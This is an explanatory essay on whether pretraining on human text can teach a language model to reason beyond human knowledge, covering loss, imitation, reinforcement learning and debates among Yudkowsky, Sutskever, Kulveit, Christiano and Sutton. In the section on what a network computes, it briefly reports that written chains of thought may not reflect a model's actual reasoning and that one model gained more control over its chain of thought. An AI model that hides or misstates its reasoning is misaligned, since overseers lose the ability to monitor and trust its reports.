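# Can training on human text teach a model to reason beyond what humans know?

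## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a program that reads and writes text. It is a neural network, which means that its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers build it in stages. In the first and largest stage, pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of writing, most of it by people. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all began this way.

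Human text contains what its writers knew, mistakes included, so a model that predicted it perfectly would seem to produce what those people would have written and nothing better. How could such a model know or do anything that people cannot? The question has become pressing because some models now appear to do so. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the company had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and that groundbreaking results began to arrive once it switched to a model that predicted text better. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had asked whether the difficulty of predicting all the text on the internet is capped at the level of human intelligence, or at that of the smartest person who wrote any of it. Some argue that training on prediction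 rewards any method that works, human or not. Others argue that a model trained to imitate people will not get past human level unless its developers add something else.

### Pretraining, one token at a time

Take the sentence "The soup was too hot to eat." A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words; here each word can count as one. The training software feeds the network "The soup was too", and the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Suppose the likeliest candidates come out like this, with all other tokens sharing the last 1/16:

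| Next token | Probability | Loss if this is the true token |
|---|---|---|
| hot | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| salty | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| cold | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| thick | 1/16 | 4 bits |

The loss is the quantity that training reduces. For one token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token the writer used. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits, so "hot", with probability 1/2, gives a loss of 1 bit. If the writer had used "thick" instead, the loss would have been 4 bits.

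Gradient descent then works out, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves all the weights a tiny step in whichever direction lowers it. After one step the network might give "hot" a probability of 0.51, for a loss of 0.97 bits. The software does the same for "to" after "The soup was too hot", and so on through trillions of tokens, processing many passages at once. The text always continues as its writer left it, whatever the network predicts, so during pretraining the network never trains on what would have followed from a choice of its own.

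Over a longer text the losses average out. *LZ Penalty* (2025), a paper on stopping models from repeating themselves, gives the standard formula:

L = −(1/n) Σ log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Here n is the number of tokens and p is the probability the network assigned to token xᵢ given the tokens before it. Researchers call L the cross-entropy loss, or log-perplexity. If the losses on four tokens are 1, 4, 2 and 1 bits, the average is 2 bits, the same as if the network had assigned equal probability to four candidates every time.

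*Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) explains that a model's average loss is also the number of bits per token needed to store the text with that model as the compressor, so a network that finds a new regularity in the text can shorten the file. *Know Your Limits* (2025) reports that the common program gzip needs 2.58 bits per byte on Wikipedia text, while methods built on transformers, the network design behind current language models, need 0.85. Gzip exploits repeated strings and common characters, so the rest of the saving has to come from regularities it misses, such as grammar and facts about the world.

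Loss cannot fall to zero, though, because the preceding text does not always determine the next word. "The soup was too" could continue with "salty" or with something else. This remaining uncertainty is the entropy of the text, a concept from Claude Shannon's 1948 work. *Know Your Limits* includes a proof that a model whose loss is pushed below the entropy of its training data gets worse at predicting text it has not seen. Nobody knows the entropy of the data that the big developers use. On OpenAI's own code, by Pachocki's figures, log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to about 0.76 for the model that began to produce new mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability given to the correct token rose from about 37% to about 47% (as a geometric average). It is not obvious why a change of that size should accompany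 a step from fluent conversation to new mathematics, and Pachocki writes that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

The loss depends only on the probabilities the network assigns. A network that had memorised which words tend to follow "soup" would therefore get the same score as one with some working model of kitchens if both gave "hot" the same probability.

### Imitation, reinforcement and search

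Imitation learning trains a system to reproduce recorded behaviour, with no reward for results. A developer might collect a million chess positions, each with the move that a human player chose, and train a network to put high probability on that move. If the player blundered, training treats the blunder as the right answer, and a network that favours the winning move has a higher loss. Pretraining is imitation learning with tokens in place of moves. Supervised fine-tuning is a later stage of imitation learning, in which the model trains on worked examples of the behaviour its developers want. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) gives the usual number of examples as thousands to millions.

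Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no record of how to do the task. The system makes attempts, something scores them, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Suppose a model tries 17 × 24 ten times and three of the attempts end in 408. A checker rewards those three, and the update raises the probability of their tokens, including the working, even if no person ever wrote the sum out that way. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to develop the Olmo 3 language models, describes a generator that writes the attempts and a trainer that computes the updates. The Olmo developers discarded problems that the model already solved too often, since those gave it little to learn from. Problems that the model never solves are also unhelpful, because there is no success to reinforce. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second network trained on people's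 preferences grades each response instead of a checker, so the score depends on human judgement. In a game, the score can come from matches against a version of the program itself, which is called self-play.

Search means examining many possible continuations before choosing a move or an answer, as a chess player considers several replies before moving. It does not change the model's weights. Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* (2025) describes a model that generates many ideas in parallel, then revises and combines them before it answers. A version that reasons for hours reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the faster version in the app reached bronze level in Google's own tests. The two versions may differ in more than time, so the gap is only a rough measure of the effect of longer reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025)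 also lists a setting that uses extra parallel computation on each question. Search can also happen within a single chain of thought, the series of intermediate steps that many models write out, when a model tries one approach, finds an error and starts on another.

Today's products combine all three. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents the whole process for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The developers pretrained a network, trained it on further text, and extended the length of text it could handle. This produced a base model, which is a language model that has only been pretrained. They then applied supervised fine-tuning, tuned the model towards preferred answers, and finished with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning and search also support each other. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train its models to think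 before answering, and the models learn in the process to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes.

"Trained on human text" thus only partly describes these systems, and even their training data includes more than human text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion text tokens, along with images, audio and video. Some of the data is synthetic, meaning that other models, including the earlier GPT-5.4, produced it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also lists data generated by other models, and Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) describes a text corpus of similar size that includes synthetic text, as well as prompts and preference data from reinforcement learning (RL). Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) mentions theorem-proving data in its RL training. If an earlier model gained a skill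 through RL and then wrote training text for its successor, the successor can pick up that skill in pretraining by imitation, although no person supplied it. A base model from 2026 is therefore not a clean test of what human text alone can teach.

It is also hard to tell what produced a given ability. The research group Epoch AI, in *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, notes that heavier reinforcement learning, more computation at answer time and written-out reasoning all arrived within the same few months. Pachocki thinks the later stages mostly draw out what pretraining has already put there, though he grants that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), sees a reason for caution in OpenAI's own graph. Loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2,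 almost three years apart, so he concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in that period must have come from what it did after pretraining.

### Three standards for "beyond"

People who argue about whether a model has gone beyond human knowledge often have different achievements in mind. It helps to distinguish three standards, all of which compare the model with its contributors. Contributors are the people, or in some experiments the simulated experts, whose text or games make up the training data.

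The weakest form of reasoning beyond what humans know is outperforming the contributors, which means doing a known task better than any of them. For example, a proofreader might learn English only from the letters of a hundred people, each of whom misspells a different few words. Most of the letters spell any given word correctly, so a proofreader who follows the majority will spell better than any of the hundred, using only spellings found in the letters.

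A new method is a procedure that no contributor used or described. For example, a pupil's teacher and textbooks might add the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time. The pupil notices that 1 + 100, 2 + 99 and so on make fifty pairs that each add up to 101, and multiplies 50 by 101 to get 5,050. Everyone in the class could reach that answer, but nobody had shown the pupil this method.

The most demanding standard is a new result, meaning a true finding or useful concept that nobody had before. For example, by combining a region's published bus and train timetables, someone might discover a route to the coast that is forty minutes faster than any the companies advertise or any passenger has tried.

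The standards are not strictly ranked, since the timetable reader made a discovery by an ordinary method and the pupil used a new method to reach an old answer. The question also leaves unclear whether the model must surpass each contributor to its training text or all of them together. Ten trillion tokens is roughly 7.5 trillion words, which would take a person reading 250 words a minute, without sleep, more than 50,000 years. No contributor has read more than a tiny fraction of that. A model could therefore know more than any one of them by having read the others, but this is a much weaker claim than saying it knows something they collectively do not.

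### What a network computes and what it writes

We can determine from a model's answers whether it outperforms the people who wrote its training text. It is harder to establish whether the model uses a new method, because the method is inside the network and the answers may not reveal it. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) makes the point by comparing training to evolution. Evolution shaped the human brain for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a sum is not thinking about either. Similarly, knowing that training shaped a network to predict tokens does not tell us how the network predicts them.

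The essay's example is predicting where each line will break in text with a fixed line width. Researchers at Anthropic examined Claude's internal workings during this task and found that the network represents quantities such as the number of characters so far as positions along a helix in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by what amounts to a rotation. The output shows only a line break, and asking Claude in a chat window would not have revealed the helix. Whether this counts as a new method depends on how much detail the description includes. Any typist also keeps count of characters and compares the count with the line width, but without using a helix to do it.

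A network's output also may not show what it computed. If the text so far is a page of homework full of errors, the best prediction of the next line may be another error, so a network could compute the right answer internally and still write a wrong one. It could also produce a faultless proof by reciting one from its training data. A written chain of thought is output too, and may not record how the network reached its answer. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra had more control over what appeared in its chain of thought than its predecessor did. Before crediting a network with a method of its own, researchers have to examine its internal workings or test it on a problem that familiar methods would get wrong.

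## The argument that prediction rewards any method that works

There is an argument for expecting networks to find methods of their own, and it does not depend on looking inside them. Yudkowsky made it in April 2023 in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. He and Nate Soares repeated it in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Taken together, the two versions rest on three premises:

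1. Some text records things that its writers could not have predicted.
2. A model that predicts those passages better has a lower loss.
3. Gradient descent strengthens whatever inside the network lowers the loss, whether or not any human thinks that way.

If all three hold, training keeps favouring better methods even after the model is as capable as the people who wrote the text. How much a network actually improves is a separate question.

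### Text that its writers could not have predicted

Yudkowsky's post points out that somewhere on the internet there is probably a list of numbers in threes: the product of two primes, then the first prime, then the second. Whoever made the list might have started with 89 and 97, multiplied them, and written "8,633, 89, 97". A network reading from left to right sees 8,633 and has to predict 89, so it has to factor where the writer only had to multiply. The smaller factor cannot be larger than the square root of 8,633, which is about 93, and there are 24 primes below that. If 89 counts as one token, a network that spread its probability evenly over the 24 would have a loss of about 4.6 bits, and one that could factor would have a loss near zero. (The 97 is then easy, since it takes only a division.)

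Multiplying primes hundreds of digits long is quick, but nobody knows a practical way to factor the product on an ordinary computer. Yudkowsky does not expect a GPT model to do it. He uses the list to show that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it did.

Few pages list primes, but much ordinary writing is also harder to predict than to write. The results section of a scientific paper reports the outcome of an experiment that the scientists ran because they did not know what would happen. A news story may report an event that nobody could have foreseen. The writers record what they observed, but the network has to predict it before seeing it. Tom Shlomi, commenting on the post, added that texts often give an outcome before the events that led to it, as when a match report opens with the score. Shlomi argued that a model shown events only in the order they happened could do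 no better than the process that produced them, but that text does not keep to that order.

A model could predict experimental results better than the scientist who reports them, even though no model can have a lower expected loss than the true process that generated its data. The process that generates a results section includes the experiment as well as the scientist, so the limit is how predictable the experiment was.

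*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model with limited computing power can learn more structure than the process behind its data contains. One of its examples is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule about their neighbours. A predictor with unlimited computation could just apply the rule, but one that can't run every step does better to learn about the objects that form on the grid, such as gliders, small patterns that travel across it. The rule contains no gliders, so a model that learned about them would have acquired a useful concept that was not in the program that made its data. Finzi and colleagues call the amount of learnable structure epiplexity, and caution that more of it does not guarantee success on any particular new task.

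*Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?* follows a single training step. The network is given a medical report about a patient who became confused and began to tremble, up to the point where the report states the level of ammonia in the blood. It assigns "elevated" a probability of 70% and "normal" 20%, but the next word is "normal", so the update strengthens whatever in the network favoured that word. The network had to infer from the case a result that the doctor could copy from the laboratory. "Gradient descent reinforces whatever works, regardless of its provenance", the supplement says, and it predicts that enough of these steps will produce a model that makes some diagnoses better than most doctors. Any one step may teach the wrong lesson, since this patient's ammonia could have been normal for a reason the report leaves out, but only a pattern that recurs across many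 patients moves the weights consistently in one direction.

A blog post from July 2026, *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, describes a variation in which doctors write up patients with a new disease that they do not understand. A network can improve its predictions somewhat by learning that "fever" tends to appear near "cough". But to keep improving, according to the post, it must eventually build a theory of the disease. That is not certain, because a table of which symptoms tend to follow which might predict almost as well as a theory, in which case the loss would hardly favour one over the other.

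### The Mars records in numbers

In another case from the supplement, the better method would have been a scientific discovery. The astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets in the late 1500s. Johannes Kepler later used those records to work out that planets move in ellipses, which Brahe never did. In *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a network trained only on texts written up to 1601 and asked to predict each position of Mars in Brahe's journal. Mars sometimes seems to stop and travel backwards across the sky. Brahe could simply observe this, but a network that had to predict it would do better if it knew how planets move.

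To illustrate the size of the reward with invented numbers, suppose each entry is one token and a network that has learned no astronomy can narrow Mars's position down to 20 equally likely options.

| Positions still possible | Loss per entry | Saving per entry |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.3 bits | none |
| 10 | 3.3 bits | 1 bit |
| 5 | 2.3 bits | 2 bits |
| 2 | 1 bit | 3.3 bits |

A network that narrows 20 possible positions to 2 raises the probability of the true one from 5% to 50%, which reduces its loss on that token by about 3.3 bits. Over 1,000 entries, the total loss falls by about 3,300 bits. But training aims to reduce the average loss over all the text. If the 1,000 entries are scattered through a trillion tokens, the average falls by only about 3 billionths of a bit. The fall in OpenAI's loss from GPT-3.5 to its mathematical model, probably about a third of a bit, was about a hundred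 million times as large.

Gradient descent never computes that average over all the text, because it works in batches. If a batch holds 4 million tokens and an entry from the journal turns up once in every billion, about one batch in 250 contains an entry, as one token among 4 million. In that step, gradient descent favours anything in the network that helps to locate Mars. In the other 249, it adjusts the same weights to suit other text and may undo the gain.

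Training puts much more pressure on a model to learn a method that helps with many kinds of text. A skill that saved a tenth of a bit on one token in every thousand would lower the average loss by a ten-thousandth of a bit per token, about 30,000 times the saving from Mars. Basic arithmetic or following an argument might save that much. Understanding orbits would also help with eclipse tables, almanacs and physics exercises, so the pressure to learn it need not come from Brahe's journal alone. Still, the argument looks strongest for general reasoning skills and weakest for a discovery that would help predict only a few pages.

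Prediction also rewards methods that nobody would call insight. The 1,000 positions amount to about 4,300 bits, and a network trained on the journal several times could lower its loss by memorising them. It could also fit a curve to past positions without learning the law behind them. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in a note that networks trained on orbits have failed to apply Newton's mechanics.

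### Whether training finds the method

Training may not find a method even if prediction rewards it. Gradient descent can only strengthen what is already present in the network to some degree, so it needs a series of small changes that each lower the loss. The Mars case has such a series, because a network that narrows 20 possible positions to 10 has already lowered its loss by one bit.

In another of Yudkowsky's examples, partial progress brings no reward. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters. Computing the string is quick, but for a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from it. If a web page lists each hash before its text, predicting the text perfectly would require breaking the function. A circuit that undid half of the function's steps would predict the text no better than one that undid none of them. In the comments on *GPTs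 are Predictors, not Imitators*, readers worked out that a network would instead learn to treat every character of the hash as equally likely, for a loss of 4 bits per character if there are 16 to choose from, and then predict the text as though the hash were not there.

Even a perfect training procedure could not teach a network to use a method that needs more computation than the network has. Finzi and colleagues use the standard example from cryptography, a pseudorandom generator, which is a short program whose output looks random. If the generator is strong, no predictor that runs in a feasible time can guess the next bit noticeably better than chance, although someone who knew the starting value could compute every bit.

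A milder version of this limit applies to ordinary text. A person may spend hours writing a paragraph, but GPT-4 had to predict each token of it in as many steps as the network had layers, a number Yudkowsky loosely put at 200. He uses this to show how demanding the training task is, but it is an equally good reason to think that a network will fail at parts of the task however long it trains.

Training sometimes fails to find a method that the network could carry out. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a very small, two-layer transformer to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers. After training on 80,800 problems with only the answers, it got about 1% of new problems right. It soon learned the digits at the two ends of the answer but never mastered the middle ones, which depend on many pairs of digits and on carries. Sixty passes through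 the data worked no better than thirteen, and a twelve-layer network did just as badly.

Bai and colleagues then trained the same two-layer design on problems with the working written out, deleting a little more of it at each stage until only the question and the answer remained. This network got every test problem right. Two layers were therefore enough to carry out a method with a lower loss, but gradient descent did not find that method from the answers alone. Adding a second training target, the running total at each digit, also helped, raising accuracy to 99%. Size may help too, since the researchers cite another team's two-billion-parameter model that reached 95% before it stopped improving.

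The design of the network also matters. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) describes a network with only 321 weights in which each cell updates from its neighbours, much as a child doing long multiplication handles two digits and a carry at a time. After learning to multiply, it made no errors on numbers 683 times as long as those in its training. Multiplication is therefore not especially hard to learn, but the small transformer's design made it hard to learn from answers alone.

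In the experiment by Bai and colleagues, the missing help came from written working of the kind people do at school. Human text is full of worked steps, and these may lead a network to methods it would never find from results alone. This is an advantage of training on text, though the methods a network learns this way are human ones.

Limited capacity is another obstacle to learning from faint pressures like the one from Brahe's journal. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, wrote hundreds of thousands of biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and mixed them into ordinary web text. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of these facts when the biographies made up a quarter of the training data or less, but began to learn them steadily above roughly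 30%. When the researchers held the share at 20%, the model still recalled almost nothing after seeing each biography about 3,000 times.

They argue that a network with limited capacity does best to use it where it lowers the loss most, and that the patterns of ordinary web text lowered the loss more per unit of capacity than the biographies did. If the biographies make up less than a certain share of the training data, even an ideal learner of that size would not learn them at all. Gu and colleagues found similar thresholds when the rare material was a small reasoning task, calculating the slope of a line through two points.

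The percentages do not apply to the Mars example, because these models were tiny by current standards and many unrelated facts take up far more room than a law of motion. The finding that the threshold falls as the model grows is more useful. A small network might learn nothing from Brahe's journal, while a much larger one, having already learned the common patterns, would have room for regularities that improve prediction only slightly. If the same holds for methods of reasoning, it could help explain why some abilities appear abruptly as models get bigger, though an experiment with invented biographies is weak evidence for that.

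### Sutskever's version

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, made a more ambitious version of this argument in March 2023. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had suggested to him that next-token prediction could perhaps match human performance but not surpass it. Sutskever disagreed. He said that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that led someone to write it, including people's thoughts, feelings and ways of doing things. A network that had learned this, he argued, could be asked what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do, and could extrapolate the answer from ordinary people even if no such person existed. Sutskever thought this would work to a decent degree, though not indefinitely.

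His version fills a gap in Yudkowsky's argument. A network that could predict the position of Mars would still write whatever Brahe was likely to write, so someone has to get it to use its knowledge for another purpose. One way to try is to ask it for the work of an imaginary genius.

But the training loss gives less support in the case of Sutskever's imaginary person. When a network predicts Brahe's journal, the next entry shows whether it was right. Nobody in the training data has the imaginary person's abilities, so the network's predictions were never checked against such a person's writing. The network might extrapolate correctly, or it might produce what ordinary writers think a genius sounds like. Training on prediction alone does not favor one over the other unless predicting some of the training text depends on the difference.

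The extrapolation therefore depends on how well networks generalise, and Sutskever has since become more doubtful about that. In a second interview with Patel, *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), he described pretraining data as "the whole world as projected by people onto text", which is close to what he had said before. But he added that current models generalise "dramatically worse than people", and that a fifteen-year-old who has seen a tiny fraction of the data knows far less but knows it more deeply. He was not withdrawing the earlier argument, but if a model generalises poorly from the problems it was trained on to others in the same field, there is less reason to trust its picture of someone more able than the people who wrote its training text.

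### Kulveit's reply

The day after Yudkowsky's post appeared, Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments. He accepted the main point, that training to predict the internet does not imply that a model stops at human level. He objected to the end of the post, where Yudkowsky wrote that the training task of GPT models is harder than being a human, and that it would therefore be surprising if they ended up thinking as humans do.

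Kulveit first objected that human brains also learn partly by predicting what their senses will deliver next, and that this task has no upper limit either. He gave the example of a friend who had worked on the data that led to the discovery of the Higgs boson, which in effect meant predicting the combined results of enormous numbers of particle collisions. He argued that, with unlimited resources, predicting the senses and predicting the internet are about equally hard, since both require understanding everything that can be understood. The two systems differ in the data they receive, the way they are built, and the resources they have. These differences might push a network towards human ways of thinking or away from them, and the difficulty of the task does not determine which.

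Kulveit also doubted that much follows from knowing which abilities would lower a model's loss. Humans would benefit from predicting lottery numbers, and some try, but he argued that this reveals very little about how humans think. Yudkowsky had imagined a mind that hears someone making up nonsense words and gives a 20% probability to the next one being "mongo". Kulveit replied that a system of any realistic size would not use much of its capacity on this, because the gain is small and the capacity needed is vast. He called the general problem one of cognitive economy. The small models that Gu and colleagues trained two years later behaved much as this would suggest, failing to learn material that needed too much capacity for the improvement in prediction it offered.

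Human error was another point of disagreement. Yudkowsky had written that GPT models learn to predict errors, which is different from learning to make them, just as an actress can know exactly which mistakes someone will make without being prone to them herself. Kulveit answered that the easiest way to predict a systematic error is often to run the process that causes it. Suppose a pupil always forgets to carry and writes 47 + 38 = 75. A network could predict this by working out the right answer, 85, then adjusting it, but it would be simpler to add the columns without carrying. In that case, training rewards the pupil's own method. Random errors, by contrast, are nearly unpredictable for any system of plausible size.

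Yudkowsky replied that he had meant something narrower, that being a human is not enough to solve the task GPT models train on. He had been answering people who thought that a network trained to imitate human text could not become any smarter than the text. Kulveit agreed that those people were wrong, but still held that one step in the post's reasoning was invalid. In later comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one reader defended the post by saying that its argument depends only on the training objective continuing to favour improvement beyond human level. Another complained that the title is about what GPT models are, while the argument is only about the task they train on.

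That complaint seems fair, since the three premises concern only what training rewards. Kulveit guessed that GPT-4 had found some algorithms independently because they helped with prediction, and had picked up others because human text reflects them.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, drew a similar distinction in the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. He expected GPT models to become much smarter than humans in the limit, but asked whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a human would say or *by* predicting it. One could ask a model how a news story will turn out, and separately ask it to predict how a person would reason through the same story step by step. To the extent that the second approach gives better answers, the model's ability comes from copying useful human steps. Christiano thought each approach would be better in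 some ways, and that models would transform the world long before copying stopped mattering.

Christiano also thought that we can learn little about a model from the difficulty of the task if the model is nowhere near perfect at it. He imagined a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees an encrypted version of the opponent's move in advance. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, so in a sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But a program that wins a third of the time has shown no skill, because random play would do as well.

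### What the authors concede

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea that training on human text is in itself a fundamental limit, but they do not claim to have shown that language models will surpass humans. In the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, they write that nobody knows whether such models will learn well enough to automate scientific and technological progress. On their *If Anyone Builds It* page about the Mars example, they say that predicting humans is enough to surpass them "in principle", and they treat it as a separate question whether current network designs, training methods and data suffice. They cite the Go program AlphaGo as evidence that a system can learn from human examples and then beat the best humans, though AlphaGo also trained against itself.

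When they drafted that page in early 2025, they judged that language models were "not quite there yet". They later added a note that models had begun to do new mathematical work. OpenAI's more recent results go well beyond that early work, but the models that produced them had also undergone reinforcement learning.

According to the same page, a model could also surpass its human teachers in a more modest way, by learning their techniques from text and applying them faster, more persistently and with fewer mistakes. Similarly, the chess computer Deep Blue examined possible continuations as its programmers might, but far more quickly. A model could outperform the people who wrote the text in this way without using any method they didn't already have.

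## The argument that imitation sets a ceiling

People who expect a model trained on human text to stop near human level have at least four different reasons. First, a perfect predictor of human text would write just as people do. Second, even a model that knew more than people do might answer a request for a brilliant proof with only the proof a person would probably have written. Third, a model that only predicts text gets no feedback on whether its own choices work. Fourth, where existing theories already fit the data, training for better prediction doesn't reward inventing a new one. These arguments often appear together, but evidence that refutes one may not refute the others.

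### A perfect predictor writes as people do

Yudkowsky asked what lowers the loss. We can also use the formula for the loss to work out exactly what a model would do once its loss could go no lower.

Suppose that, after a given passage, people continue with token x in a fraction p(x) of cases, and that the model gives x the probability q(x). The model's average loss at that point is the cross-entropy, which splits into two parts:

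−Σ p(x) log₂ q(x) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) + Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)]

cross-entropy = entropy of human text + divergence of the model from it

The entropy depends only on what people write, so training cannot change it. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if q(x) equals p(x) for every token. (This follows from substituting z = q/p into ln z ≤ z − 1, which is an equality only at z = 1, then multiplying by p and summing over all tokens.) So the loss is lowest when the model gives each continuation exactly the probability it has among human writers. If that model writes by sampling tokens from its own probabilities, it makes their mistakes as often as they do.

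Suppose that three-quarters of the people who write "The capital of Australia is" go on to write "Canberra" and a quarter write "Sydney". Three models might predict the next word as follows:

| Probability of "Canberra" | Probability of "Sydney" | Average loss | Part due to divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25% | 0.81 bits | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 0.19 bits |
| 99% | 1% | 1.67 bits | 0.86 bits |

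The model that is nearly certain of the right answer has the highest loss, well above that of a model that gives each answer a probability of 50%. Gradient descent would push the nearly certain model back towards giving "Sydney" a probability of 25%.

The mathematics is correct, but it implies less than people sometimes suppose. The fractions p(x) depend on everything earlier in the text. An almanac will hardly ever name Sydney as Australia's capital, while a hurried forum post might do so often, and a model at the minimum would match both. It needs the right answer to match the almanac, so it may still have that answer when it writes "Sydney", like the network that continues a page of faulty homework.

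Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, use an example from earlier work by Christiano and others to show how a predictor can represent more than its output reveals. A network predicts the pictures from a security camera in a vault that holds a diamond. The diamond either stays where it is or is taken by a thief, who puts up a screen so that the camera still shows a diamond. The correct prediction is the same picture in both cases, but a network that arrived at it by working out what happens in the vault would represent the theft internally. Hubinger and colleagues think of a language model's training data as the output of a very wide camera pointed at the world. Like Sutskever, they expect a capable predictor to model the world around the writers as well as the writers themselves, though it can leave distant things vague. This is one of several hypotheses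 they list about what networks learn, another being that they learn a loose collection of rules of thumb.

The limit also matters less for tokens that record an observation, such as Brahe's measurements of Mars's position, than for tokens the writers had to come up with themselves, such as the steps of a proof.

People can also use a model in ways the argument doesn't cover. If the first model in the table always gave its most likely answer, it would name Canberra every time, and reinforcement learning could reward it for correct answers rather than typical ones. So the argument shows only that a model won't do better than its writers if it was trained solely to predict, its loss has reached the minimum, and it samples from its unaltered probabilities.

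### Asking for work that nobody has written

Knowledge in a network is of little use if nobody can get it out. To get a brilliant proof from a base model, a person has to supply text that such a proof would follow, and the model may assign a higher probability to some other continuation.

Hubinger and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3.5 the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", which is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The model wrote that there was no single solution, then described what one might involve. This was a sensible prediction because most documents with that heading would not contain a solution. When they added "ARC Technical Report" before the heading, referring to a respected research group, the model wrote an introduction to a report that presented a full solution. They acknowledge that nobody could tell whether this was the model's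 best attempt at solving the problem or only at sounding like someone who had. The model had also been fine-tuned, and adding the same words did not seem to work on the base model.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the wording can matter so much. Suppose that of every 1,000 pages announcing a proof of some famous conjecture, 999 contain a flawed one. Given such an announcement, a good predictor will almost certainly continue with a flawed proof, even if it could write a sound one. Now suppose that signed endorsements from experts accompany 90% of sound proofs but only one flawed proof in 1,000. Among endorsed pages, there are about 0.9 sound proofs for every flawed one, so adding endorsements raises the probability of a sound proof from 0.1% to 47%. Hubinger and colleagues suggest similar evidence, such as cryptographically signed endorsements, news stories from reliable outlets,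 and signs that a page was not posted on April 1st. But the evidence only changes which sort of page the model predicts, so a model that cannot work out a sound proof will still write something that only looks like one.

Hubinger and colleagues see a particular difficulty with tasks that nobody alive can do. A model that predicts present-day text will treat such work as nonexistent or fictional. Asking for a page from 2050 may not help, because models seemed to treat such a page as text written now with a false date. When the researchers asked an earlier GPT-3.5 model whether newspaper articles were authentic, it often accepted an article dated before 2022 and rejected the same article with a later date. Its answers were not very reliable, since it sometimes accepted the article again when the date was 2100 and also accepted a report of snow in New York in July. The researchers suggest that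 developers could label training text with its date and source, or train the model on text in chronological order, so that it learns to predict text from the real future.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* also describes a "max human" level, which covers anything a group of highly capable people could achieve in, say, five years under perfect conditions. Hubinger and colleagues use this level to discuss safety, not to set a ceiling on what prediction can produce. They argue that if someone asks for work no human society could do, the model will infer that an AI wrote it and predict what that AI would write, and nobody knows what goals such an AI would have. So by their account, a good predictor asked for superhuman work does not necessarily fall back on human-level work. It has to extrapolate to an author whose work is not in its training data, which leaves the same doubt about quality as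 Sutskever's imaginary genius.

Some evidence suggests that a model can give better answers than a plain question elicits. Astral Codex Ten retells a story from *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus, in which a user asked a GPT model a question and got a stupid answer. When the user asked how a super-smart AI would answer, the reply was much better. Janus's explanation is that the model was at first continuing a text in which someone asks a question, and such texts need not contain good answers. A single anecdote about an old model proves little, and a smart answer is not a superhuman one, but the story does show how a model can answer poorly even when it is able to do better.

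Developers have since made the elicitation problem less visible. Reinforcement learning from human feedback leaves a model playing one character, a helpful assistant, in nearly every conversation, and that character tries to solve the problem it is given. Hubinger and colleagues guessed that this kind of training mostly brings out abilities the model already has. If so, a base model shouldn't be judged by its first answer, and the elicitation problem limits what prompts can draw out of the network more than what the network can do. Base models now also train on text written by other models, so the most likely continuation of a hard problem may no longer be what a person would write.

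### Learning without a goal or feedback

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for helping to found reinforcement learning, raised a more basic objection in *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with Patel. He said that language models learn from records of what a person did in some situation, with the implied lesson that they should do the same. In his view, they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen, and they can't find out that they were wrong because nothing in their training defines a right thing to say.

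Patel answered that next-token prediction looks very much like predicting what comes next and learning from the surprise. Sutton replied that the next token is what the model should say, not how the world responds to what it says. He also did not accept that predicting tokens counts as a goal, because the predictions do not influence the tokens that arrive.

The Mars journal is a counterexample to part of this, because its next token records what happened in the sky. Sutton's description is much more accurate for tokens that a writer chose than for tokens that report a result.

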